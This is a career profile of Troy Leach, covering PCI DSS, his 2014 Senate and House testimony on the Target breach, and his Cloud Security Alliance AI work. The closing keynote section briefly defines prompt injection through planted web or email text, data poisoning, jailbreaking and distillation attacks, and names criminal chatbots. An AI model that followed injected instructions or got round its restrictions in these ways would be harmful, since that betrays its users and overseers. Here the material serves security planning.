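# Troy Leach's career: from payment card standards to AI security

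## Building the payment card standards body, 2006 to 2021

Troy Leach works on security standards, the rules companies follow to protect data, and on programs for checking compliance. He is Chief Strategy Officer of the Cloud Security Alliance (the Alliance), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, controls and certifications for cloud computing and AI. In September 2026 the Alliance also named him Executive Director of the CSAI Foundation, its body for AI security and safety, as Lagonsin reported in *Cloud Security Alliance names Troy Leach to AI body* (2026). Before joining the Alliance, he spent about fifteen years at the PCI Security Standards Council (the Council), which writes the security rules for payment card data.

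The little public information about Leach's early career comes mostly from short biographies by employers and event organisers. The Cloud Security Alliance's staff profile, *Troy Leach*, lists a Master of Science from Syracuse University covering telecommunications and network management as well as information security management, but gives no year for the degree. A 2014 speaker note on the page for RSA Conference's *PCI* lists 18 years of work in systems administration, network engineering, IT management, security assessment and forensic analytics, so he probably started around 1996. At American Express he led the incident-response programme and reviewed more than 300 cases of compromised account data. He had worked in technology, financial services and hospitality, according to a Cloud Security Alliance press release from August 2022.

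Leach said in a 2016 interview, American Banker's *PCI's CTO on the Future of Card Security*, that he had once been chief technology officer of a small merchant. In Integrated Solutions For Retailers' *The Man Behind The Standard* (2009), he mentioned that he had also worked as an assessor under HIPAA, the US law on health records. He did not name either employer.

### Why the card networks founded the Council

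American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa announced the Council on 7 September 2006, in PCI Security Standards Council's *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006). They already had a standard. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) dates from December 2004, as American Banker reported at the time, and the new body was to maintain it. (The "first release" of September 2006 in the Council's own timeline, PCI Security Standards Council's *Celebrating 20 Years*, was in fact version 1.1.)

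The stated motive was to "make this simpler for everyone", according to a launch statement quoted in Feig's *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security*. Each network had its own security requirements, and a shop that accepted all five brands of card had to deal with all five networks. In a 2018 interview with the PCI Security Standards Council, Leach likewise said the goal was a consistent approach, reached by aligning the founding companies' existing requirements. He had begun his answer with "Market confusion" in 2016 when American Banker asked him to describe the industry without PCI in as few words as possible.

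Each founding card network had one seat, and Seana Pitt, a vice president at American Express, chaired the Council. The networks kept control of the rules, but banks, processors, merchants and equipment makers could comment on proposed changes and elect or join a board of advisors, which first sat in May 2007 with 31 members. In autumn 2020, Leach told Focus, a podcast on the business of higher education, that the five founders shared governance equally and that more than 800 companies took part.

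The networks also kept control of enforcement. The Council writes the standards and approves the firms that check compliance, but each network decides which merchants must prove they comply, what proof it will accept and what fines to levy. A merchant's obligation to comply normally comes from its contract with its acquirer, the bank that handles its card payments.

Within two weeks of the launch, Avivah Litan, an analyst at the consulting firm Gartner, said the Council was needed but saw a problem in that the five brands would each have to enforce the standard differently, according to ATM Marketplace's *PCI security council draws fire* (2006). She was right, and the brands still enforce the shared standard separately. By 2016, American Banker reported, some merchants were questioning the cost of compliance and complaining that the Council had no power compared with the card brands. There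 were also suggestions that another body should oversee the mandates.

### One shop under PCI DSS

PCI DSS has twelve requirements, which the PCI Security Standards Council groups under six goals. The table paraphrases them from the Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Quick Reference Guide* (2022). According to the Council, the later revision, v4.0.1, added and deleted no requirements. *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (Malone, 2026) noted that the Council was inviting comments on v4.0.1 in June 2026.

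| Goal | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Secure network and systems | 1. Install and maintain network security controls, such as firewalls. 2. Configure every system securely, which includes changing default passwords. |
| Protect account data | 3. Protect stored data. 4. Encrypt cardholder data sent over public networks. |
| Manage vulnerabilities | 5. Protect systems from malicious software. 6. Develop and maintain secure software. |
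| Control access | 7. Limit access to people whose work requires it. 8. Identify and authenticate users. 9. Restrict physical access. |
| Monitor and test | 10. Log and monitor all access. 11. Test security regularly. |
| Security policy | 12. Support all of this with policies and programmes. |

A shop might have a card terminal at the till, a back-office server that holds some card numbers, a website that accepts payments, and a computer for tracking stock. The owner first has to work out which machines the standard covers. It covers the terminal, the server and the payment website because they handle card data. It also covers anything with an unrestricted connection to them, and anything that could weaken their security if an intruder took it over, such as the server that checks staff logins. The stock computer is exempt only if the shop isolates it so well that a criminal in full control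 of it could not affect the card systems. This isolation, called segmentation, saves money because the shop has fewer machines to secure and assess.

The shop also must not store the full magnetic-stripe data, the PIN or the card verification code once the bank has authorised a payment. It must make any card number it does store unreadable.

Next, an Approved Scanning Vendor (ASV), a firm the Council has qualified, scans the shop's systems from the internet for vulnerabilities. The shop may have to submit a scan report every quarter.

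Depending on the card networks' rules, the shop either needs a full assessment or, if eligible, can assess itself with a questionnaire, often a shortened one. A Qualified Security Assessor (QSA), an independent firm approved by the Council, typically does the full assessment, testing every requirement that applies and writing a Report on Compliance. In both cases, the shop signs an Attestation of Compliance declaring the result and sends the documents to its bank. If there are gaps, it fixes them and files an update.

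A shop that cannot meet a requirement as written, for a documented technical or business reason, can use a "compensating control" instead. Version 1.1 of the standard allowed this in 2006, after years in which, Litan said, "everyone did it anyway". Her example was a merchant that does not encrypt its card data but keeps it on a separate part of the network and restricts access very tightly. A shop that outsources its payments remains responsible for its own compliance, even if the company that runs them has passed an assessment.

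The Council learned very little from this process about small merchants. Leach told Integrated Solutions For Retailers in 2009 that 6 to 7 million merchants worldwide had to follow PCI DSS, that the networks had the smaller ones fill in the questionnaire, and that "we never see the results". In the magazine's own survey, 63% of respondents said someone had deemed them compliant, and when asked who, 60% said they had assessed themselves. Asked whether that was acceptable, Leach replied that validation was up to each card brand.

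He then distinguished compliance, which has to hold every day, from validation, which happens once a year. As a HIPAA assessor, he had visited a medical facility where the records closet was unlocked and people walked in and out. The staff told him not to worry, because they locked it when their auditor came and the auditor passed them. The Council itself relied on annual assessments and had no quick fix for this problem. Seven years later, he still described the shift from a point-in-time check to a continuous process as a goal for the next three years.

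### Leach's titles and his share of the work

Leach was at American Express when the Council took shape. In the Council's farewell post, *Troy Leach Says Farewell to PCI SSC*, Executive Director Lance Johnson (2022) called him "a key driver of the Council's formation" and a member of its first technical working group. *Troy Leach* (2025), a speaker biography from the conference organiser Terrapinn, lists him as that group's "first chairperson". Both can be true, but the claim that he was chair needs some caution because Johnson did not mention it, though he had every reason to in a tribute. The claim concerns only the working group, not the Council, which Pitt chaired.

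Shortly after the launch, the Council hired Leach as Technical Director and its second employee. Johnson did not say when. Bob Russo became the first General Manager in March 2007, and if he was the first employee, Leach probably joined later that year.

Leach was still technical director in June 2009. By March 2010 he was Chief Technology Officer, his title when the security blogger Anton Chuvakin interviewed him and Russo in *RSA 2010 EXCLUSIVE PCI Security Standards Council Interview* (Chuvakin, 2010). He kept the title for more than nine years, including when he testified to the Senate in February 2014, until at least 22 October 2019. In an interview of that date, *How the Council is Evolving to Secure the Future of Payments* (Goodspeed, 2019), he explained that his role was moving from standards to relations with the companies that use them, and that he would lead a new Stakeholder Engagement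 group.

By autumn 2020 Leach was Senior Vice President, Engagement Officer for Market Intelligence and Stakeholder Engagement. *Troy Leach*, his author page at the PCI Security Standards Council, describes his duties as finding out what the industry needs, sharing information and raising awareness. He left this post in January 2022. The Alliance's profile mentions only "CTO and Chief Standards Architect", so a reader could easily conclude that he ran the technical side until he left.

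Johnson credited him with an "essential role" in creating the QSA and ASV schemes and their training, a credential for individual practitioners, forums for acquiring banks, the Technical Advisory Board and the annual Community Meetings, but did not specify what Leach did in each. Terrapinn says he oversaw the early assessor programmes and "all standards development for over 15 years". That figure is too high, because he moved away from standards in late 2019, about thirteen years after the Council began.

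The most specific claim, from the RSA Conference note, is that Leach developed and implemented a quality assurance programme to make the approved assessment firms' work consistent. The PCI Security Standards Council (2008) announced a programme of this kind, covering QSAs and ASVs, on 17 November 2008, while he was Technical Director. The next year he said its purpose was to ensure that two assessors would reach the same opinion, whether they worked for the same firm (some had more than 100 assessors) or for different ones. Merchants choose their own assessors, so without some check, lenient assessors would attract business.

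The Council grew from one standard to fifteen, and Johnson said Leach's "stewardship" had helped to bring this about. Leach counted nine standards in September 2016. The additions included rules for PIN-entry devices (2007), payment applications (2008), point-to-point encryption (2011) and card production (2013). The Council produced these standards under the governance of five card networks, and hundreds of companies commented on drafts. Leach said in 2018 that one standard had drawn more than 1,500 comments, which took hundreds of hours to review. He was the senior technical officer of that process for most of its history, but neither Johnson nor the Alliance credits him with drafting any particular requirement.

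### What phones, cloud services and software changed

Leach recalled in 2016 that thieves a decade earlier mostly stole card data from back-office servers or the rubbish. His interviews from 2017 to 2019 are largely about how this had changed. In 2018, he said the founders "could not have anticipated" how smartphones and cloud services would affect payments.

Customers had traditionally entered their PINs on a physical keypad with built-in encryption. In December 2017, the podcast page *Episode 69* (Peabody, 2017) described a forthcoming standard that the host had discussed with Leach. It would let customers type their PINs on the screen of an ordinary phone or tablet, provided that the merchant also had the right card-reading hardware. The Council published the standard in March 2018. A standard for taking contactless payments on a merchant's own phone followed in December 2019, and in autumn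 2020 Leach described work on another that would combine contactless payment with PIN entry.

Cheap devices also brought in sellers who had never taken cards before. Leach put the number of merchants at 8 to 10 million in 2006 and 22 million in 2016, though the 2006 figure is uncertain because he had cited 6 to 7 million in 2009. Few shops with one or two branches have anyone to read a technical standard, and he admitted in 2016 that reaching them was "an area we struggle with". One response, in 2018, was an online tool that helps small businesses identify their type of payment set-up and its common risks.

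Two other technologies made stolen data less valuable. Tokenization replaces a card number with a substitute value that is of little use to a thief. Point-to-point encryption scrambles card data from when the terminal reads it until it reaches the payment processor. If a shop uses them well, a criminal who breaks into its server may find no card data worth selling. The Council published requirements for encryption services in 2011 and for companies that issue payment tokens in December 2015.

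Software and the cloud were harder to fit into the old model because so much of the work now happened outside the business. Leach told Goodspeed that applications in 2006 were "much more static with less reliance on third-parties". In 2019 the Council published a framework for designing and maintaining payment software securely, and by the autumn of 2020 it had a cloud task force with contributions from Google, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft.

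PCI DSS needed a larger revision, version 4.0. Leach said in October 2019 that it would include statements of intent, so that assessors could see what each requirement was for. This led to the "customized approach", which lets a company with mature risk management meet a requirement's objective by its own method. For instance, it could add machine-learning tools that look for unusual behaviour to its older scans for weaknesses. The company has to document the method, and the assessor has to devise tests for it because no standard test exists. This makes the standard more flexible, but it also relies more on assessors' judgement, which the 2008 quality programme was meant to make more consistent.

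The Council also shared an early draft of the standard for the first time, and got more than 3,200 comments. In autumn 2020, Leach hoped to finish it by the middle of 2021 and did not expect any new requirements to become mandatory before the start of 2024. Version 4.0 came out in March 2022, two months after he left, and the last of its new requirements became mandatory on 31 March 2025.

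## Defending industry-written standards before Congress, 2014

Leach, still the Council's Chief Technology Officer, testified about thefts of card data from large American retailers before a Senate Banking subcommittee on 3 February 2014 and a House Financial Services subcommittee on 5 March. Members asked why the thefts had happened under the industry's own security rules and whether the government should have a role in those rules.

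### The Target breach

The theft at the retail chain Target worried them most. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the first hearing, cited public reports that it ran from about 27 November to 15 December 2013, during the Christmas shopping season, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Safeguarding Consumers' Financial Data* (2015). On 19 December Target announced that thieves had taken data from 40 million credit and debit card accounts. On 10 January it added that they had also taken the personal information of 70 million customers, as a member recalled in the House Financial Services Committee's *Data Security* (2014). Some people were probably in both groups, so the total is between 70 and 110 million.

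The two sets of data carried different risks. A thief with a card number, expiry date and security code can spend money from an existing account. Names, email addresses and phone numbers help a fraudster pose as the customer's bank and ask for the card details. Edmund Mierzwinski of the consumer group U.S. PIRG thought fraud on existing accounts was the bigger danger, and complained that the free credit monitoring Target offered would do nothing to stop it. Banks also had to pay for replacement cards. James Reuter, an executive at FirstBank in Colorado who spoke for the American Bankers Association, said his bank had reissued almost 65,000 cards at about $5 each.

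William Noonan of the Secret Service, which was investigating the breach, told senators he did not believe Target had been storing the card data. The criminals collected it as it passed through the payment process. This matters for judging Leach's advice, much of which was about storage.

### What a chip protects

Most American cards in 2014 had only a magnetic stripe. The data on a stripe never changes, so a criminal can copy it onto a blank card to make a working counterfeit. An EMV chip (named for Europay, Mastercard and Visa, which developed the standard) adds data that changes with each transaction, so copying the data from one transaction does not produce a usable card. A PIN is used separately to show that the person holding the card is its owner.

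Leach supported chips and, when Warner pressed him, chips with PINs, but he objected to treating them as sufficient. He told the senators that a chip card still passes its account number to the merchant "in the clear", meaning in readable form. Someone who steals the number will struggle to make a fake card but can type it into a website. Noonan made the same point about chip and PIN to the House subcommittee.

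His example of an attack that chips do not stop was memory scraping. A shop may encrypt the card numbers it stores and sends, but if its payment software handles a number in readable form, even briefly, that number sits in the computer's working memory. Malware on the machine searches that memory for anything that looks like card data and sends out a copy, whether the number came from a stripe or a chip. In *Statement of Troy Leach*, his written evidence to the Senate, Leach (2014) described how the Council's newest terminal requirements addressed this. Terminals had to block software that was not on an approved list, disable themselves if anyone tampered with them, and reset every 24 hours to clear malware from memory. The reset limits how long malware can run, though a busy till handles many cards in that time.

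Leach's broader remedy was for merchants to keep less data that thieves could steal. "If you do not need it, do not store it," he told the senators. For card data that merchants do have to handle, he recommended point-to-point encryption, so that a memory scraper on the shop's computers captures only scrambled text, and tokenization, which protects the records the shop keeps.

Encryption and tokenization work best together. Mallory Duncan, general counsel of the National Retail Federation, pointed out in written answers that tokenization often happens only after the bank has approved a payment, so encryption has to protect the card number until then. A newer form of tokenization would close that gap. David Fortney of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by banks, told the House subcommittee about a trial in which the customer's phone holds a token from the start and the merchant never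 receives the real number.

If Noonan was right about how the thieves worked, the advice on storage would have done little to protect Target's 40 million cards. The relevant advice was to encrypt card data at the terminal. Leach wrote to Senator Mark Kirk after the hearing that chips would not have prevented the recent breaches either, but would probably have made the stolen data less valuable by making counterfeit cards harder to produce. Mierzwinski, who disagreed with Leach on much else, also thought chips would not have stopped the Target theft.

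### Senator Warren's question

In his written statement, Leach argued that Congress should leave card security standards to the private sector. He said Congress had accepted this principle in a 1995 law that directed the government to rely on private standards rather than develop its own. In his view, private standards arrived sooner, suited the market better and cost taxpayers less. More than a thousand organisations worked with the Council, and he doubted that any agency could match its "expansive reach, expertise, and decisiveness". He thought a government standard would probably be less effective against current threats and slower to adapt to new ones. He asked Congress for stronger law enforcement abroad, stiff penalties and more sharing of information about threats.

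The claim about speed is only partly right. The Council revised its standards every three years and issued guidance in between. Warner said standards from bodies such as NIST, the federal standards agency, sometimes took seven years. But he also said the field changed every month, and three years is slow by that measure too.

A bigger weakness is that Leach argued against only one option, having an agency write technical rules. Earlier that afternoon, Jessica Rich of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, had described a law that would require every company to put someone in charge of security, assess its risks and adopt safeguards. It would fine companies that did not comply and leave the technical detail to industry standards. A rule of this kind already covered some financial firms. Senator Robert Menendez proposed a similar legal standard, based on performance,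 that named no technology. The Council could have gone on writing its requirements under either scheme, so Leach's points about speed and expertise are not objections to either. He did not join the exchange when Menendez raised the idea with the other witnesses.

Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized the record of private standards. She said the United States had left standard-setting to private organisations and was now far behind Europe and a target for attackers around the world. "So why should we leave this to organizations like yours?" she asked.

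Leach called this a fair question. He said that the US had not moved to chips but had the world's best tools for monitoring fraud, and that merchants could adopt tokenization and point-to-point encryption more cheaply. Warren asked again why the country lacked basic chip and PIN. Leach replied that the question "is probably not for a standards body like myself" and that the Council's role was to develop secure standards for the technology in use.

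This accurately described who did what. Reuter told Warren that the card networks had set the American timetable for chips in 2011. He had already told Warner that the timetable gave the industry a strong incentive to move by October 2015. Duncan later explained the incentive for merchants, which was that the networks would stop guaranteeing them payment in cases of fraud if they had not switched. Banks issued the cards and merchants bought the terminals. The Council certified chip terminals but could not make anyone use them.

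It was a poor answer to Warren, though. She wanted to know why Congress should trust private organisations, and the networks that controlled the timetable also controlled the Council. Leach had cleared the Council of blame for the delay but had not defended the private system he was asking Congress to leave alone. Warren noticed this and told him that his testimony had gone beyond offering good standards to anyone who wanted them, and that some government pressure might be necessary.

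Reuter gave a better answer, saying that other countries had adopted chips early because their telecommunications were less reliable, not because of fraud. If that is true, Europe's lead is weak evidence that governments manage card security better. But his explanation does not account for why the American networks waited until 2011, and Reuter conceded that there had been "conversations before that".

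### Retailers and consumer advocates

Duncan mainly complained that the industry had made merchants guard data that was exposed on the cards themselves. The number was printed on the front, and he said "a reasonably sophisticated 12-year-old" could copy the stripe. He wanted banks to issue cards with both chips and PINs, and said that British fraud had fallen by 70% after a similar change. American banks were planning to use chips with signatures. To support PINs, he cited Federal Reserve figures showing fraud losses of $181 million on debit purchases with a PIN and $1.11 billion on those with a signature. He did not say how many purchases of each kind these totals covered.

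In his written statement, he then argued that the Council had pushed costs onto merchants when other measures would have reduced fraud more, or more cheaply. He quoted Avivah Litan, a Gartner analyst who had thought the Council necessary in 2006 but now wrote that the standard "has largely been a failure" given its original purpose. He also objected that merchants had to encrypt card data but the networks could not accept it encrypted, so someone had to decrypt it on the way. His source on the networks' limits was a 2009 industry newsletter, published two years before the Council's requirements for encryption services. Those requirements did not settle the complaint, because in 2014 Leach was still recommending the technology rather than saying that everyone in the payment chain had to support it.

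Duncan had an interest in moving costs from shops to banks, and Leach was not neutral either, since he spoke for a body that the card networks ran. Both wanted stolen card numbers to be worth less, but Leach mostly described what merchants could do, while Duncan focused on what banks and networks should do.

Mierzwinski blamed the networks more than Target. He told the Senate that making merchants add security to magnetic-stripe cards was like trying to put "disc brakes on a Model T, airbags on an Edsel". He described the two largest networks as a duopoly that disliked new technology and competitors. He also asked Congress to find out whether merchants had enough say in the Council and whether any regulator reviewed its rules. He wrote that merchants sat only on what might be "a meaningless 'advisory' board".

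A month later Mierzwinski told the House subcommittee that he had understood the Council to be "totally controlled by the banks and the card networks", to the detriment of innovation. He was right about the networks, which held all the controlling seats, but banks, like merchants, could only comment and advise. Leach would presumably have answered by pointing to the hundreds of comments that, according to his written statement, the Council had received on the latest version of PCI DSS. Mierzwinski's criticism was about control, though, and the comments show only that the Council consulted outsiders, not that outsiders could overrule a card network.

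On technology, Mierzwinski was closer to Leach than to some of the legislators. He did not want Congress to mandate chip and PIN or any other product, because the law would hold back newer technology.

### Was the standard at fault?

In the House, Representative Gregory Meeks asked whether it mattered that no federal law set security standards for merchants, and whether the Council's standards needed updating after the breaches. Leach answered that the industry enforced the standards through banks' contracts with their merchants. He said existing requirements addressed many of the methods that the media were reporting, and that investigators, after examining a breach, typically list the requirements that had failed.

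Leach gave this answer before the investigations had finished. His superior Bob Russo, the Council's General Manager, had been similarly confident a month earlier. In eWeek's *PCI Set to Testify on Security Standards* (2014), Russo said his "gut feeling" was that nothing was missing from the standard, though he wanted to see the forensic evidence.

Another problem with the argument is that PCI DSS covers so much, from passwords to staff training, that an investigator can probably find some failed requirement after almost any break-in. Such a finding suggests that the standard called for sensible precautions, but it doesn't show whether a large retailer can keep all of them working every day, or whether an assessor would notice if it did not. Duncan, describing the retailers' view, said they faced fines for non-compliance after a breach even when they held a certificate of compliance.

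Kirk wrote to Leach that Target had counted as compliant at its annual audit in September 2013, and asked whether this was really the best standard. Leach replied that a merchant that had passed its audit generally fell out of compliance only by making insecure changes after the auditor left, and that companies had to treat security as daily business. He had said much the same in 2009, with his story of the records closet that staff locked for the auditor. He repeated the argument in a video interview with Information Security Media Group at the 2014 RSA Conference, saying that the standards were not failing but that companies were not applying them continuously.

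Leach's answer to Kirk left out another possibility, that the assessor had missed something. The Council knew assessors varied in quality, since it had set up a programme in 2008 to make their work more consistent. Leach did not say which explanation fitted Target. He did correct Kirk's belief that the Council audited large retailers. The Council audited nobody, and banks and card networks decided how often a merchant needed an assessment.

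He told Representative Blaine Luetkemeyer, who had asked about making careless merchants share the cost of fraud, that liability, like enforcement, was a matter for the banks and their merchants. These answers were correct, but they meant that the only witness from the card security system could not speak for the parts of it that legislators most wanted to change.

### Would fraud move online?

In his written statement, Leach assumed that once chips were common in the US, fraud would move to "less secure transaction environments". There was a precedent in Britain, where Warner said fraud in face-to-face purchases had dropped dramatically after chip and PIN, while online fraud had risen by "something like 30 percent". He compared this shift to squeezing a balloon.

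Duncan cited an estimate at the hearing that 90% of US card fraud already happened without a physical card, mostly online. If that was right, chips in shops could prevent at most a tenth of it. The estimate would also support Leach's emphasis on protecting the card number. It fits poorly with Duncan's own emphasis on replacing the cards, although he also wanted PINs for online purchases.

None of this tests the prediction for the US, where the networks' October 2015 deadline was still twenty months away. A proper test would compare counterfeit fraud with online fraud before and after that date, and adjust for the growth of online shopping, because online fraud could rise with sales even if no criminals had switched from fake cards.

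Leach made a second forecast at the end of the House hearing, when Luetkemeyer asked where things would be in five years. He hoped that by then criminals would find no valuable card information to attack. That was too optimistic, as version 4.0 of PCI DSS, published eight years later, still had a whole requirement on protecting stored account data.

### How often he testified

According to biographies on the RSA Conference site and the Council's own events site, Leach testified "on several occasions" before House and Senate committees, but neither gives dates. He certainly testified at the two 2014 hearings, and probably at least once earlier, because Russo told eWeek on the day of the Senate hearing that both he and Leach had testified before.

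The Council sent other representatives to several hearings. Robert Russo spoke for it when a House Homeland Security subcommittee asked whether the card standards reduced cybercrime (Russo, 2009, *Prepared testimony of Robert Russo*). The U.S. House of Representatives also lists him as a witness at a hearing with Target's finance chief. On 4 March 2014, the day before Leach's House appearance, Russo provided the Council's evidence to two House Science subcommittees (Russo, 2014, *Statement for the Record*). By May 2015 the Council had a new General Manager, Stephen W. Orfei, who represented it before the full House Financial Services Committee (Orfei, 2015, *Statement of Stephen W. Orfei*).

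## Moving to the Cloud Security Alliance and into AI, 2022 to 2024

The Council announced on 4 January 2022 that Leach was stepping down after fifteen years. Johnson, its Executive Director, compared his departure to the quarterback Tom Brady leaving the New England Patriots, but did not give a specific reason for it or name a new employer.

In March Leach joined the Cloud Security Alliance as Security Executive in Residence, an advisory post. On 2 August the Alliance announced that he had become its full-time Chief Strategy Officer, reporting to the offices of the chief executive and the president. He would handle corporate strategy and outside work on financial services, payments, cryptocurrency and related government activity, and would speak at industry events. The announcement did not mention AI, and much of the job resembled his last post at the Council.

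According to the ICM Conference's speaker biography, Leach also founded a consulting practice that advised on blockchain, cloud services and "zero trust", a security approach in which a network checks every request, even from users already inside it. The biography gives no founding date, so it is unclear whether the practice filled the gap between January and March. According to the Alliance's staff profile, he also sits on advisory boards, advises universities on cybersecurity courses and has been a director of the standards body ANSI X9, though the profile does not name the boards or universities.

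### The Alliance and its STAR registry

Jim Reavis launched the Alliance in 2009 and is still its chief executive. It publishes research, trains and certifies security professionals, and sells corporate memberships. Its central document is the Cloud Controls Matrix, a catalogue of 197 security objectives in 17 areas, according to Microsoft's *Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) STAR Attestation*.

A company that moves its systems to the cloud has to know which security tasks the provider will do and which remain its own. According to ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, the provider usually looks after the buildings, the equipment and the host operating system that runs the shared hardware. The customer's share depends on the service. A shop that rents a bare virtual server must update that server's own operating system and any software it installs. If the shop subscribes to a finished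 accounting application instead, the provider does those jobs, but the shop still decides which employees get accounts. Tasks can be missed when each side assumes the other is handling them. Leach knew a version of this problem from shops that outsourced their payments.

STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk), which the Cloud Security Alliance launched in 2011, helps customers see what a provider does. Anyone can search the public registry for free and download a provider's assessments, which also help clarify the division of duties. The registry held more than 2,000 assessments in April 2024, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluate the Security of Your Cloud Service Provider* (2024).

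The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk (STAR)* describes the programme's two levels. At Level 1 the provider assesses itself by answering more than 250 questions based on the Matrix, and updates its answers every year. At Level 2 an outside firm audits the provider against the Matrix and an established standard. An audit based on SOC 2, the American accountants' scheme for reporting on service companies, expires after one year. A certificate based on ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, lasts three years. There is also a version for Greater China.

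STAR relies on commercial pressure rather than the contracts and fines used to enforce PCI DSS. Cloud providers join voluntarily, to attract customers or to avoid filling in a separate questionnaire for each one. A customer can ask an unlisted provider to submit an assessment, and a large customer could presumably insist, but a small shop has little leverage over a cloud company.

STAR is more open, though, because anyone can read a cloud provider's questionnaire, while not even the Council saw those of small merchants. A false answer is therefore easier to challenge, even though no independent auditor checks it at Level 1. The Cloud Security Alliance told customers they could trust that a provider that had put effort into a submission was "serious about security". That inference is weak, because a careless provider has the same commercial reasons to fill in the form. The Alliance now also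 offers an optional AI check of Level 1 answers, with up to ten scoring attempts for $595, but it scores only what the provider wrote and doesn't test the provider's systems.

Level 2 is closer to a full PCI DSS assessment by an approved firm and has the same weakness, which Leach had illustrated with the locked records closet.

### The AI Safety Initiative

The Alliance began working on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In an early blog post, it proposed a white paper on how attackers and defenders could use ChatGPT, how someone could attack the system itself and how businesses could use it securely. ChatGPT wrote a first version. On 24 April 2023 the Cloud Security Alliance (2023) released its first guidance on ChatGPT and invited others to help plan its AI work. *Security Implications of ChatGPT*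 (Cloud Security Alliance, 2023) credits Kurt Seifried and Sean Heide of the Alliance's staff among its contributors. By June, Reavis (2023) was describing the same four topics as the pillars of the Alliance's research in *Perspectives on AI*.

In July the Cloud Security Alliance appointed Caleb Sima, who had co-founded two security companies, to chair its AI Safety Initiative and develop its AI strategy and guidance (Cloud Security Alliance, 2023). The Alliance formally launched the initiative on 12 December, with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as partners (Cloud Security Alliance, 2023). Experts from universities and governments, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, also took part. By then more than 1,500 people had joined, and working groups had begun to meet on technology and risk, governance and compliance, controls, and organisational responsibilities.

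The Initiative promised free guidelines, templates and tools to help organisations of any size use AI safely, ethically and legally. It also planned training, credentials for individuals and certification for organisations. Most of this is security and compliance work for companies that deploy AI, whereas "AI safety" often means preventing powerful AI systems from causing serious harm themselves. The Initiative came closest to that when it aimed to structure today's safeguards so that they would help prepare for "much more powerful AI systems".

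Like the Council, the Initiative gave large companies a say in guidance about their own products. In 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Safety Initiative* listed twelve members of the Executive Leadership Council, which sets the Initiative's direction. Six worked for the five founding partners, and others came from government and non-profit bodies. The card networks' control of the Council mattered more, however, because the Initiative's guidance was voluntary.

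Neither the July nor the December announcement mentions Leach. The Initiative's page lists him as one of nine observers on the Executive Leadership Council, six of whom were Alliance staff. It does not explain what observers do or when he became one. The Cloud Security Alliance also lists him with its Financial Services working group, which fits his original remit. These sources don't support calling him the Initiative's founder or leader, but he presented its plans to an outside audience a month before the formal launch.

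### The "Mariner Guide" keynote

He did so in Orlando, at a conference that the security software company Qualys held from 6 to 9 November 2023, according to Qualys' *QSC Americas 2023*. Qualys lists his talk among four keynotes. The talk appears to be the earliest detailed public record of his work on AI. His 27 slides, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Mariner Guide to Protecting Regulated Data in Cloud and AI*, are mostly short phrases and questions, so they show his topics more clearly than his arguments.

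Leach, a scuba diver, compared generative AI to waters that nobody had fully charted. The subtitle, "Why it can't be completed and how we will write it", made the same point about guidance. He predicted that online software would use language models everywhere and that the big cloud companies would be their main suppliers. If so, many businesses would get AI from companies whose security they already had to assess.

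#### Attacks and benefits

Criminals could use AI to phish, gather information about targets and write polymorphic code, which is malware that keeps changing its form to evade detection. Leach named FraudGPT and WormGPT, chatbots marketed to criminals. He also listed attacks on AI systems themselves. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text the system will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the system will follow them. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with a model's training data.

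"Authentication will never be the same," he wrote on one slide, citing fraudulent phone calls and deepfakes that defeat biometric checks. This was the threat closest to his old field, since a criminal who can imitate a customer's voice and face could fool a bank that recognises customers by either.

Leach expected AI to help defenders by improving code, automating compliance work and letting applications repair themselves. It would also keep more current lists of each program's components, so that a company could quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affected it. Analysts would connect evidence about threats much faster, and AI would improve "fuzzing", feeding a program unusual inputs to expose its weaknesses.

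The slides give no evidence of how common the attacks were or how well the defences worked. Their only statistics are about the cloud. One is that 45% (apparently of companies) had had security problems caused by misconfigured systems, but the slides cite no study for it. Several of the benefits could also help attackers, who can use the same tools to search for weaknesses. Leach acknowledged this two months later, when he told The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, that he expected both more secure code and "faster exploits of known vulnerabilities".

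#### The cloud model from 2009

One slide applied three ideas from the Alliance's 2009 archives to generative AI: describing a service in layers, dividing responsibility for each layer between provider and customer, and managing the risks with a framework of controls. Leach added questions about where generative AI fit in this scheme, such as whether to treat it as an online service or an application, and whether the model was public or private.

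A bank whose staff use a public chatbot depends on the provider for the model and its safeguards, but can still control what staff type into it. A bank that runs a private model on rented servers takes on more of the work, including deciding who can use the model and what data it can read.

The comparison helps with assigning tasks, but it fits less well when nobody knows how to do the task reliably. A cloud provider can update an operating system to close a known hole, but a model that has learned from private records is harder to fix because deleting the original file does not remove what the model learned. Leach himself asked how to "eliminate parts of a dataset".

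#### Training, prompts and guardrails

That question was one of nine that Leach set out in three columns. Under "Pre-Training", he asked how to train a model in a way that reduces the risk of data poisoning, jailbreaking (persuading a model to ignore its restrictions) and distillation attacks, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a copy. He also asked how to limit the sensitive data that outside companies retain, a concern close to his 2014 advice that merchants store less data.

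The column on prompts covered how a model reacts when users ask it to play a role and how it handles the developer's standing instructions. Leach also asked how long to let its answers be and what "temperature" to use, a setting that controls how much the model's word choices vary. In the column on "Untraining and Guardrails", he asked what limits to put on the model's answers and how to ensure that input classifiers work. These filters examine a request before the model answers it.

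The slide lists questions without answers, so a security team could use it to plan its work but not to judge whether a system was safe enough to use. Different questions also needed answers from different people. A bank using a commercial model could choose a temperature setting, but only the model's developer could change how it was trained.

#### Frameworks before laws

Leach advised companies to follow a security framework, which he called staying "between the buoys". He conceded that many frameworks were still being developed, but thought they would make the handling of sensitive data more consistent and help companies prepare for regulation. His examples of regulation included the EU's data protection law, which was already in force; its AI Act, which legislators had not yet adopted; and a California bill.

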